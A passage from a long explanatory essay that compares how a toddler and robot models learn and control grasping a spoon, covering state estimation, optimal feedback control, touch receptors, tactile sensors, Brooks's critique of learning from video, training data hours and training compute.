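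Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp proposed that the earliest corrections use a separate estimate for each sense, because combining them would take too long. If so, the first responses to each sense should add up, but Kasuga and colleagues found that they did not. This is evidence against the proposal, but it does not establish how the senses interact. *Visually-updated hand state estimates modulate the proprioceptive reflex* reported that removing or distorting the cursor weakened the slower of the two stretch reflexes, whereas Kasuga and colleagues found no clear change in the size of the response. In their experiment, Kasuga and colleagues removed the cursor at the same moment as the push, which may have been too late to affect the reflex.

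### Correcting only the errors that matter

Once the brain knows where the hand is, it still has to choose what to do. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002 that it does this by optimal feedback control. In their theory, the brain chooses at each moment the command that best serves the goal from wherever the arm is, rather than following a planned path.

Todorov and Jordan show in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that such a controller does not correct deviations that don't interfere with the task. If a child can hold a spoon anywhere along 4 centimetres of its handle, a hand that drifts 1 centimetre needs correction if it drifts to the side, but not if it drifts along the handle. Unnecessary corrections take effort and can make the movement less accurate, because muscle force varies more when the brain sends stronger commands. The theory therefore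 predicts that movements will vary most in the directions that least affect the task.

*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (Diedrichsen, 2007) tested the theory with ten people who held a robotic handle in each hand and moved both hands 10 centimetres at the same time. On one day, each hand controlled its own cursor and had its own target. On another day, the same movements controlled a single cursor at the average position of the two hands. In half of the trials, a robot pushed one hand to the side.

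If a push moves the left hand 4 centimetres off course, the shared cursor is off by 2. The left hand can return the full 4 centimetres, or both hands can move 2 centimetres each. If effort grows with the square of the correction, as the theory usually assumes, the costs are

one hand: 4² = 16

both hands: 2² + 2² = 8

so both hands should help. With separate cursors, the right hand should do nothing, because moving it would spoil a movement that was going well.

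People behaved this way. With separate cursors, only the pushed hand made a correction. With a shared cursor, the other hand began to help 190 milliseconds after the reach started, even when the cursor was invisible. When the hands shared a cursor and neither was pushed, their final errors also tended to cancel out. *Flexible Switching of Feedback Control Mechanisms* found a similar difference when participants switched between the two tasks.

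The match is impressive because Diedrichsen set the model's cost weights from undisturbed movements and then used the model to predict how the unpushed hand would respond to a push. But the model treats the arm as a simple mass with forces acting on it, and some of Todorov and Jordan's simulations are simpler still. A real arm has many muscles, which makes the best commands much harder to calculate. Rather than calculate them, the brain may have learned habits that are good enough and look optimal in simple tasks.

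### Saving computation and hiding delay

Limiting sharp vision to one area saves computation. Internal models and state estimation add computation that a brain with instant, accurate senses would not need. Optimal feedback control mainly saves physical effort. It lets the brain avoid planning a detailed path in advance, but the brain still has to estimate the hand's position before it can decide that an error is harmless.

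The added computation may be small. Diedrichsen's model of both arms tracks 56 numbers, including positions, speeds, forces and recent sensations. Updating them and calculating the next commands takes under 10,000 FLOP. At a thousand updates a second, a one-second reach would need under 10 million FLOP, less than a millionth of the total for the StarVLA grasp. A model with ten times as many numbers would need about a hundred times as much, or at most about a billion FLOP. These figures exclude finding the spoon and deciding how to hold it, which probably take most of the computation, as they do in π0.5.

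The brain may use more computation for prediction than the equations require. If Byrnes is right that the cerebellum largely compensates for slow nerves, a robot would not need some of the operations in the child's total.

Much of the arm's springiness comes from the muscles and tendons themselves, so it requires no computation and acts immediately, before even the spinal reflex can. In Diedrichsen's experiment, the arm resisted a sideways push like a spring with a stiffness of about 130 newtons per metre, so a 1-centimetre push met about 1.3 newtons of resistance.

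### What robot controllers borrow

Action chunks resemble the part of a human reach that runs before feedback arrives. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a task typically took 4 to 40 chunks. Chunks reduce computation because the large network runs less often, but they make the robot slower to react. The nervous system, by contrast, uses extra computation for prediction to compensate for delays.

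Suppose the spoon slips just after a robot running π0.5 has taken its pictures. With the fast software, the robot spends 46 milliseconds computing the current chunk, half a second carrying it out and another 46 milliseconds computing the next one, so it responds after about 590 milliseconds. A person who sees the same slip responds in 90 to 150 milliseconds. Most of the robot's delay comes from the choice to finish each chunk before taking new pictures. If it took them as soon as each computation finished, the delay would fall to about 92 milliseconds, similar to a person's.

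The controllers at a robot's joints work more like the spinal reflexes, with much shorter delays. Many simply hold each joint to its planned position, so they correct harmless deviations along with harmful ones. A compliant controller makes the joint behave like a damped spring:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × speed

Suppose an error in the robot's estimate puts the target 1 centimetre below the surface of the table. An arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre would press down with 50 newtons, enough to trap the spoon or damage the gripper. With the human arm's stiffness of 130 newtons per metre, it would press with 1.3 newtons. The robot can then slide its fingers along the table to the spoon without knowing the table's exact height. But a soft arm sags under a load and positions itself less precisely.

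State estimation is common in robotics too, where engineers use the same equation to combine readings from cameras and joint sensors. PredVLA, the small simulated controller, works more like the brain because it relies on predicting its own sensor readings. Large models such as π0.5 may learn something like an internal model during training, but they don't have to predict what they will see next to produce a chunk.

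### A toddler's reach

These human timings all come from adults, and a toddler is much clumsier. Her hand may speed up and slow down several times on the way to the spoon, while an adult's usually does so only once. She may also open her fingers too wide, close them too late or knock the spoon off the table. Slower nerve signals probably account for some of this. She has also had little practice from which to build an internal model, and the model has to predict the movement of an arm whose length and weight keep changing.

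An adult's reach is therefore harder for a robot to match than a toddler's. The one-second reach in the comparison of operations is quick for a small child. If she needs two attempts of three seconds each, her brain performs about six times as many operations, counted the same way. On the central estimates, her total would rise from about 50 times the robot's to about 300 times.

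## What hands and touch contribute

Fingertips rarely land exactly where the brain aimed them, but in most grasps this does no harm because the soft flesh deforms around the object. This compensates for an error of a millimetre or two before any signal about it reaches the brain. A robot with a rigid gripper has to avoid the error, or detect and correct it.

### Soft fingertips and coupled fingers

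Like the soft arm that meets a table too early, a soft fingertip that closes slightly too far presses only lightly. It also touches the handle over a larger area than a metal finger would, which helps to stop the spoon from twisting. If the contact is a round patch of radius r with even pressure, the largest twist each finger can resist is about

⅔ × μ × N × r

where μ is again the coefficient of friction and N the force of the finger. Holding a 50-gram spoon 2 centimetres from its balance point creates a twist of 0.01 newton-metres. With μ at 0.5 and a patch 5 millimetres in radius, each of two fingers must press with 3 newtons. A hard finger with a patch of only 1 millimetre would have to press with 15. The skin's structure helps too. According to *Synthetic and Bio-Artificial Tactile Sensing*, its folds make a grasp more stable and the fat beneath them makes it firmer.

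Tendons similarly help shape the grasp. The muscle that bends a fingertip lies in the forearm and pulls on a long tendon that crosses all the joints of the finger. When the handle stops the part of the finger nearest the palm, the same pull keeps bending the other joints until they close around the handle too. Neighbouring fingers also share some muscle and tendon, so they tend to curl together. Some robot hands copy this, with one motor pulling a cord through several joints. A hand with three separately driven joints in each of five fingers would have to set 15 angles to fit the spoon. But coupled fingers are worse at moving independently, for instance to turn the spoon over within the hand.

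Compliance, the ability to give way, probably saves little computation in joint control, which takes almost none anyway, but it could save much more in vision. If a rigid gripper had to locate the handle twice as precisely, and π0.5 needed twice the image resolution in each direction to do so, each picture would become 1,024 tokens instead of 256. The vision-language model's computation would then rise from 3.1 to about 12 TFLOP per chunk.

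### The nerve fibres of the hand

To adjust the grip when a spoon turns out to be soapy, the brain needs signals from mechanoreceptors, the nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch or vibration. The usual count of 17,000 mechanoreceptors per hand is strictly the number of nerve fibres that serve the palm side. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) traces the number to *Tactile sensibility in the human hand* (Johansson and Vallbo, 1979), which reports recordings from 334 touch units, made through needles in the arm nerves of conscious people. Many fibres branch, and the same skin contains more than 155,000 endings of one type alone.

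Fast-adapting fibres respond only while the skin is moving, but slowly adapting ones keep signalling under steady pressure. The counts below come from Corniani and Saal, and the frequencies from *Surface strain measurements of fingertip skin under shearing*.

| Fibre type | Number per hand | Nerve ending | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I | 7,310 | Meissner corpuscle | Small slips and flutter, best at 5 to 50 Hz |
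| Slowly adapting I | 4,250 | Merkel cells | Steady pressure, edges and local strain |
| Slowly adapting II | 3,230 | Ruffini corpuscle | Skin stretch |
| Fast-adapting II | up to 2,200 | Pacinian corpuscle | Fast vibration, best at 200 to 300 Hz |

Each square centimetre of fingertip skin has about 141 touch fibres of the type most sensitive to small slips, compared with 25 in the palm.

About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, roughly 60 times as many as serve the palm side of a hand. If processing grows with the number of incoming fibres, touch accounts for only a small part of the brain's computation.

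### How grip follows load and slip

In *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, Johansson and Westling (1984) asked nine people to lift a small object between thumb and index finger, hold it about 2 centimetres above a table for ten seconds and put it back. The object usually weighed 400 grams. Its sides were sandpaper, suede or silk, and the light was too dim for people to see which. Instruments in the object measured grip force, lifting force and vibration.

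People squeezed for about 0.08 seconds, and then grip and lifting force rose together in a nearly constant ratio. The ratio of grip to lifting force was higher for more slippery surfaces. With a heavier object, both forces rose for longer but the ratio hardly changed. This simplifies control, because the brain can set one ratio to suit the friction and scale the grip with the load. If a spoon needs 1.3 newtons of grip for each newton of load, and a lump of yoghurt raises the load from 0.5 to 0.7 newtons, the grip should rise from 0.65 to 0.91 newtons.

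*Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* reports that people held a 6-gram object only slightly more tightly than necessary, by 0.11 newtons with sandpaper and 0.15 newtons with rayon. A margin this small is safe only if the brain quickly detects when the grip is too weak.

When the surface changed, people in Johansson and Westling's experiment began with the grip that had suited the previous surface. They started to adjust it about 0.1 seconds after contact. If the adjustment was too small, the object sometimes slipped slightly, and 60 to 80 milliseconds later the balance of forces changed for the rest of the lift. This response is slightly faster than the first response to vision, and people rarely noticed the slips.

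Johansson and Westling then numbed the thumb and index finger of three of the participants. The sequence of the lift stayed the same, but the grip no longer adapted to the surface. Silk usually slipped at first, and even when the fingers slid right over the object, the grip did not tighten automatically. The participants had to decide to squeeze harder, and then kept squeezing harder with the rougher materials too. The initial squeeze, normally under a tenth of a second, could last up to a second, and the grip was typically five times as strong as normal when lifting began.

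Two people alternated hands, always lifting sandpaper with a numb right hand and lifting various materials with a normal left hand. The right hand gripped harder after the left had lifted something slippery, so the brain had evidently stored the friction in a form either hand could use.

It is less clear how much prediction depends on touch. *The effects of digital anaesthesia on predictive grip force* (2001) found that people with numb fingers gripped harder than necessary but still timed their grip to match the load. *How predictive is grip force control*, which examined grip without any feeling from the body, concluded that predictive control needs intact feedback. The results are compatible if numb fingertips leave enough feeling elsewhere in the arm, or if the internal model lasts through an experiment but gradually deteriorates without sensation to update it.

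### Robot hands and touch sensors in 2025 and 2026

The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reviewed the alternatives in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He says nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

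Touch sensors are improving faster. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-fingered gripper fitted with two pads of FlexiTac, an open-source design. Each pad measures pressure at 32 by 16 points, about 99 times a second. Together the pads have 1,024 points, about half the number of touch fibres in two human fingertips (about 2,000). The bigger shortcomings are that the rest of the hand has no sensors and that 99 readings a second cannot capture vibrations above about 50 Hz, including those that Pacinian corpuscles detect best. The robot's program also uses only the reading nearest to each of its time steps.

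Another common design uses a tiny camera to film the back of a soft gel pad, which gives much finer detail but usually only a few dozen pictures a second. These sensors typically cost a few hundred dollars each. FlexiTac pads are cheaper to make, but Yang and colleagues found that replacing a worn pad with a new one changes the resting signal. A network trained with the old pad may then misread the new one.

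Touch adds little computation, even when the method is wasteful. Yang and colleagues enlarge each pad's 512 readings into an image of about 50,000 pixels and run it through the network they use for camera images, which needs around 3.6 billion FLOP per image. At 30 steps a second, two pads would add about 1 TFLOP to a five-second grasp, roughly a twentieth of the StarVLA total.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

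Brooks was writing about humanoid robots, which their makers hope to sell as replacements for manual workers. He calls the idea that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who expected humanoids to displace those robots, but the validity of his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

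Figure and Tesla, two humanoid robot makers, announced that they would train robots largely on video of people doing chores. Brooks objects that video shows how hands move but not the forces and sensations that guide them. He points to two films from Johansson's laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. The films show only one person, who had no time to adapt to the numbness, but the result fits the grip-force experiments.

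The makers hope that enough data will produce dexterity, much as it produced speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases. Speech programs cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods first developed for telephones. Image programs arranged the camera's readings in a grid and used convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole picture and was inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into tokens and give each a position in a space where related words lie close together. Touch, he says, has no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying the signal, so nobody knows the right way to prepare the data.

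Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn a rule that maps current sensor readings to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, as in the phases and contact events that Flanagan, Bowman and Johansson described. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

### The same robot with and without touch

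To test the value of touch directly, Yang and colleagues trained the same network on the same demonstrations, with and without the pads and with and without a wrist camera. Every version kept two other camera views. The table gives success rates over 60 trials for the three tasks on which they tried all four combinations.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker from an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
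| Push a plug into a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera, though for the plug the difference could be chance. On two of the tasks, the rates were lower with both than with touch alone, but this could also be chance. The experiment used one kind of robot and trained each network only once.

Touch mattered less for objects in plain view. The robot placed a rigid block successfully in 15 of 25 trials, with or without touch. A dry spoon alone on a table is probably more like the block than the marker in the bag. But touch did help the robot pick up an eraser, the first step of the whiteboard task. It raised successful pickups from 31 to 42 out of 60 with the wrist camera on, and from 23 to 48 with it off.

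Touch data can help even if the finished robot has no touch sensors. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes TacitTouch, which learns from touch readings during training but acts from camera images. On a real robot, it raised average success from 50% to 72.5%. When the experimenters halved the image brightness, π0.5 without touch succeeded 39% of the time, TacitTouch 66%, and a model with working touch sensors 74%. This supports Brooks's claim that ordinary video lacks something important, but also suggests that a robot trained on better data can recover much of it by sight.

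### Replies to Brooks

Recordings of human touch are starting to appear. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) combined a fixed set of robot demonstrations with recordings of people that included touch. On three tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, average success rose from 0% with no human recordings to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. Over five tasks, the full model succeeded 70% of the time. Success fell to 42% when the model still received touch but no longer learned to predict future touch, and to 26% with vision only. Learning to predict touch therefore seems to matter for robots, as it does for people. Training on the human recordings alone gave 0% success, so the model still needed robot demonstrations.

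It may be possible to generate some of the missing data. *ViTacWorld* (2026) describes a model that produces matching camera and touch recordings. Adding two rounds of these generated recordings to real demonstrations raised a touch-equipped π0.5 from 43% to 79.5% on four real-robot tasks.

The weakest part of Brooks's argument is probably the claim about carefully designed processing. Many newer vision models have dropped convolution. The image encoder in π0.5 learns from data how the patches of a picture relate, so its remaining hand-designed structure is little more than a grid, which a pressure pad already provides. Yang and colleagues processed data from their pressure pad with a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and it worked well.

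A general-purpose model can apparently use touch too. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) put OpenAI's model in control of a robot, with and without pictures from touch sensors. In one attempt to pull out a key, the model without touch kept turning it at the same depth. With touch, the model eased the twist when the contact area became distorted, and pulled once the area was round again. Adding touch raised success on three tasks from 30% to 90%, from 80% to 100% and from 60% to 100%, but the tasks were chosen because touch had helped.

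How a program uses the touch signal still makes a large difference. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), the new model succeeded in 77.5% of attempts at six tasks after 50 demonstrations of each, while the best comparable model with touch reached 45.2%. The new model starts from a network already trained to interpret touch readings, so Brooks may be right that the signal needs preparation, even if a network can learn to do most of that preparation.

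Another reply is that people can do delicate work through a robot while feeling little or nothing from its fingers. Yang and colleagues recorded 235 demonstrations of operators taking a marker from the bag, of which 203 (86%) succeeded. The trained network succeeded in 50% of attempts with all its cameras but no touch. The operators may have had a better view or felt some resistance through the controls, but the difference still suggests that part of the robot's difficulty lies in what it has learned rather than what it can sense. Brooks could fairly answer that the operators had spent a lifetime learning how objects feel.

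A reader of Brooks's essay made a similar point by citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel. Another reader argued that a machine might learn the same tasks from other sensors. Brooks accepted this and said he objected only to using ordinary cameras alone.

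Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensing. It may still have had indirect information about force, because a joint that stops short of its target shows that something is pushing back. A lock also guides the key once the tip is in, so the task takes less precision than it seems to. The robot would not have this kind of guidance when lighting a match or holding a soapy spoon.

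## How toddlers and robots learn to grasp

A two-year-old has been reaching for things for about twenty months. General-purpose robot models learn to grasp from recordings that can run many times longer than the child's whole life, although their training probably uses a similar amount of computation to the child's learning.

### From the first reach to the spoon

Babies can typically reach and hold something they are looking at by around four months. At first they press the object into the palm with the whole hand. By about nine months, many can pick up something small between thumb and index finger. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lists skills that at least three-quarters of children have by a given age: reaching for a toy by 6 months, picking up bits of food between thumb and finger by 12, trying to use a spoon by 18 and eating with one by 24.

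About a year passes between pinching small things and eating with a spoon. In *The Emergence of a Tool-Using Skill in Infancy*, Connolly and Dalgleish (1989) filmed children aged about 11 to 23 months eating at home. The youngest often dipped the spoon in the dish repeatedly, or sucked it, without connecting the two actions. Later they carried it from dish to mouth, though often with nothing on it. Then they learned to load it, and finally to correct themselves, for instance by going back for more when they noticed the spoon was empty. They also tried many grips before settling on a few.

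McCarty, Clifton and Collard (1999), in *Problem Solving in Infancy*, gave infants of 9, 14 and 19 months a spoon loaded with food to see which hand they would use. The handle pointed sometimes left and sometimes right. When it points right, an infant can grasp it with the right hand, thumb towards the bowl, and easily put the food in their mouth. If they use the left hand, the bowl ends up on the wrong side. The 9-month-olds mostly used their preferred hand whichever way the handle pointed, and sometimes put the wrong end in their mouths. The 14-month-olds also often chose the wrong hand, but tended to correct their grip on the way to the mouth. The 19-month-olds usually picked the hand that suited the handle. All three groups could grasp a spoon, but the oldest could also tell in advance which grasp would get the food into their mouths.

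Children get a huge amount of practice. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reported that infants of 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour at play. At that rate, six hours of play a day would mean about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. For hands, the best evidence is probably *Infant Exuberant Object Play at Home* (Herzberg, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022), which found that infants of 13 to 23 months spent most of their time handling objects. They typically held each one for only about ten seconds and moved among dozens of toys and household items.

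A child who handles objects for six hours a day from the age of five months will have had about 3,500 hours of practice by her second birthday, only a small part of it with spoons. She will have been awake for perhaps 8,000 hours by then.

### Where a robot's experience comes from

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation (remote control) and combine camera images with the robot's joint positions. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, compares teleoperation to puppetry, which takes similar skill and patience. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and 20,000 for the LingBot-VLA model.

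Video from cameras that people wear while they work is much cheaper, but it contains no motor commands. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, get around this by describing human and robot hands with the same set of measurements. They record the position and orientation of each wrist and its five fingertips, which takes 108 numbers for two hands. They measure each wrist's movement from the start of the action chunk, and each fingertip relative to its wrist. A network can then learn to predict both human and robot movements. When the robot acts, another program converts the predicted fingertip positions into joint angles.

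Small amounts of human data can help a lot. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites the EgoMimic experiment, in which two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data worked better than three hours of robot data. In another experiment, DexWild, adding human data raised the success rate in unfamiliar surroundings to 68.5%, nearly four times the rate with robot data alone. But DexWild's results got worse when the proportion of human data was too high.

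A third source is simulation, often combined with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used about 13,000 years of simulated practice, accumulated by running thousands of simulated hands at once. The real hand still solved the hardest scrambles only about a fifth of the time.

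Goldberg says that simulation works well for flying and walking robots but is unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on slight deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic roughness, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Some developers now use a video model to generate synthetic recordings instead. According to NVIDIA's *R²D²*, this let the company develop its robot model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, rather than spending months collecting data manually.

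Real robots can also learn by trial and error. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven arms made 580,000 attempts to lift objects out of bins. This took about 800 hours of robot time, less than a quarter of the toddler's 3,500 hours. The trained network then succeeded in 96% of attempts with objects it had never practised on, but the robot could only lift things out of bins. Sergey Levine, who worked on QT-Opt and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, says in his 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data* that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations.

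The largest datasets have grown quickly. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, and The Robot Report gives a figure of half a million hours for the company's next model, GEN-1. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which learned from over 100,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) and *DreamDojo* (2026) used human video, as did Dyna Robotics (2026) for its DYNA-2 model.

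| Learner | Hours | Kind of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old | about 3,500 | Handling objects |
| π0 | about 10,000 | Robot data |
| LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 | Robot data |
| EgoScale | over 20,000 | Human video with hand movements |
| DreamDojo | 44,000 | Human video |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | Real-world recordings |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | Recordings from robots and other devices |
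| GEN-1 | 500,000 | Real-world recordings |
| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | Human video |

The general-purpose robot models use more hours of experience than the toddler, from about three times as many for π0 to nearly 300 times as many for DYNA-2. But the hours are not equivalent. The toddler chooses what to pick up, feels it and finds out at once whether her grip worked, while most of these models learn from someone else's movements.

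### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg compares robot data with the text and pictures used to train large vision-language models, which he estimates would take a person roughly 100,000 years to read or view. A calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, that a model might train on.

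When Goldberg wrote, the largest reported teleoperation dataset held roughly a year of data and had taken less than a year to collect. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years to collect. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg says computer vision will not be able to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images in the foreseeable future.

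His remedy is to put robots to work early. Engineers would combine learned networks with conventional methods, such as calculating an arm's path from geometry, so that the robots are reliable enough to sell. The robots would then collect data on the job and gradually take on related tasks. He has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics. The company's parcel-sorting machines collected 22 years of data over four years while handling more than 100 million packages, which is good evidence that the approach can work for a narrow task.

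The 100,000-year forecast assumes that data is collected at a constant rate, which is its weakest part. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours a week, or nearly 60 years of data per year. At that rate the gap would take about 1,700 years to close, but if the rate doubled every year it would take about eleven. A section of the company's page is headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but the company sells robot models and has a commercial interest in making that claim.

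Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing text with video. A person reads about 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, in an hour. A robot with three cameras that runs π0.5 twice a second takes in 5.5 million image tokens an hour. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would correspond to about 310 years of robot data. That is surely too low an estimate, because most of the image tokens repeat the previous picture, but the size of the gap depends on the unit.

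A robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot. Many robot models start from a network that has already learned from text and pictures, so they don't have to learn from robot data what a spoon looks like. The toddler manages with two years of experience, which shows that so much data isn't necessary in principle, though robots don't have her way of learning.

Improvements in other AI models may reduce the need for robot data, which is slow to collect. In an essay on robotics and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), Michael suggests that such models might one day build far more realistic simulations or infer the missing hand movements in existing video. But Michael thinks it quite possible that robots will need that data anyway, and notes that AI coding agents have not yet greatly accelerated robotics.

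### Levine's doubts about substitutes

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that data from simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. These substitutes are useful only if a person designs a way to map them onto the robot, such as a rule for converting a human hand's movements into a gripper's. The robot can then learn only the behaviour that the mapping preserves.

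Levine also expects the problem to grow as models improve. Suppose a network trains on pictures of real and simulated spoons, and the simulated ones have slightly wrong reflections. A weak network may miss the difference and apply what it learned in simulation to the real spoon. A stronger one can tell the two apart, and may learn separate behaviours for simulated and real spoons. Developers could hide the difference by removing detail from the pictures, but that would make the network worse at seeing.

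Readers raised some good objections in the comments. One pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills, which substitute for real matches. Another thought that simulations might improve faster than the networks' ability to detect them. A third argued that for a robot with human-like hands, video of people could match the robot's own movements more closely than data from a robot with a simple gripper.

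The evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. Errors in predicting how far a real robot's wrist would move fell by about a fifth, but errors for the fingertips showed no consistent decline, which they suspect is due to inaccurate tracking of human hands and the physical differences between people and robots. This fits Levine's argument, because the fingers still have to hold the spoon after the wrist moves the hand to it.

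Other results favour the substitutes. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a study, HumanScale, in which training on human data worked better than training on the same number of hours of robot data. Dyna Robotics first trained DYNA-2 without robot data, and says a pair of five-fingered robot hands then needed only 13 minutes of additional data to twist open a bottle cap. Levine could still call the million hours of video a supplement, because the hands also needed the additional data.

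Generalist AI's data are harder to classify. The company collects them with thousands of robots and other devices, and it says it records people using a pair of hand-held grippers. Levine would consider such gripper recordings a substitute for robot data, even though the objects and forces are real. He has a commercial interest too, because Physical Intelligence has invested heavily in robot data. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says robots could "very soon" start to improve from their own experience at work, especially if their first jobs are narrow.

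Once robots collect their own data, someone has to decide what they should practise. On the podcast *Automated*, Levine borrows an idea from child psychology called the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a learner can manage only with some help. For example, a parent might load a spoon and let the child carry it to her own mouth.

### Training compute

A two-year-old has lived for about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds. If her brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s, the range Erdil uses, her total so far is

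lowest: 6.3 × 10^7 × 10^14 = 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

highest: 6.3 × 10^7 × 10^16 = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Carlsmith's plausible rates would extend this range tenfold in both directions. Using data up to mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 robot models that had handled real objects. The table compares some of these models with the child and with Grok 4, a large language model.

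| Learner | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| QT-Opt (2018) | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand (2019) | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| Two-year-old | 6.3 × 10^21 to 6.3 × 10^23 |
| π0.5 (2025) | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Helix (2025) | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| GR00T N1.5 (2025) | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The compute totals for the three robot models from 2025 all fall within the range estimated for the child. At the central rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, her total almost exactly matches that of π0.5, but her figure is so uncertain that the match is a coincidence. QT-Opt, which only learned to lift things out of bins, used about 1/450 of the lowest estimate for the child.

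Most of the computation in these totals probably has little to do with grasping. The child's total includes what her brain does while she sleeps, learns to talk and recognises people. Epoch AI's figures include the training of any network that the robot model builds on, so the total for π0.5 includes training its vision-language model on pictures and text. Robot-specific training usually takes much less computation. The most in a subset of ten models was about 10^23 FLOP, for GR00T N1.5, which also used synthetic and simulated data.

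By a rough calculation, one pass through π0's 10,000 hours of robot data takes about 1% of Epoch AI's total training compute for the model. One action chunk takes about 3.3 trillion FLOP to generate and about three times that, or 10^13, to train on. At two chunks per second of data, one pass takes 7 × 10^20 FLOP. Each further pass would add the same amount.

One reason the child needs less experience may be that her brain does more computation for each second of it. Her brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, while one training pass for π0 uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP for each second of recording, a fiftieth as much. Erdil argues that the brain must also have better learning methods than present AI, since AI systems use similar or greater amounts of compute and far more data. He suggests that the brain may generate some of its own training data and concentrate its computation where it is most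 useful.

Epoch AI finds that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. This figure compares the two groups' trend lines in August 2025. The robot trend line is high partly because it includes PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system that used a large language model unchanged as its planner. Two models from 2025, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, used much less, about 0.1% and 0.01% of Grok 4's training compute.

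Many of the strongest robot systems come from laboratories that also train far larger models, so these laboratories could presumably use more compute to train robots. Epoch AI concludes, mainly from experts' private and public statements, that a shortage of data is an important constraint. It left out most of the systems it found, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute even roughly.

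Robot training has grown a good deal since then. Dyna Robotics' announcement gives no compute figure, but if DYNA-2 needs as much computation per second of video as π0 needs for robot data, one pass through a million hours takes about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. If DYNA-2 is as large as DreamZero, the total would be closer to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The first figure is within the child's range, and the second is three times the top of that range.

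Some newer systems inherit even more training compute. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) attached a small action network to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters. If a tenth of those parameters are active for each token and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. When GPT-6 Astra controls a robot directly, as in the touch experiments, Epoch AI's rule counts all of the model's training compute as the robot's. Counting compute this way would eliminate the hundredfold gap without any more training on robot data.

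### Evolution and the genome

The child's total starts at birth, so it leaves out the evolution of her brain. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals that were bad at seeing and grasping tended to leave fewer offspring, so she was born with a brain suited to learning both. If that counts as training, her total rises by an enormous and largely unknown amount. The robot's total also leaves out some computation, though much less. It covers the training of the finished model but not the experiments that led engineers to its design, or the computation used for simulations and synthetic data.

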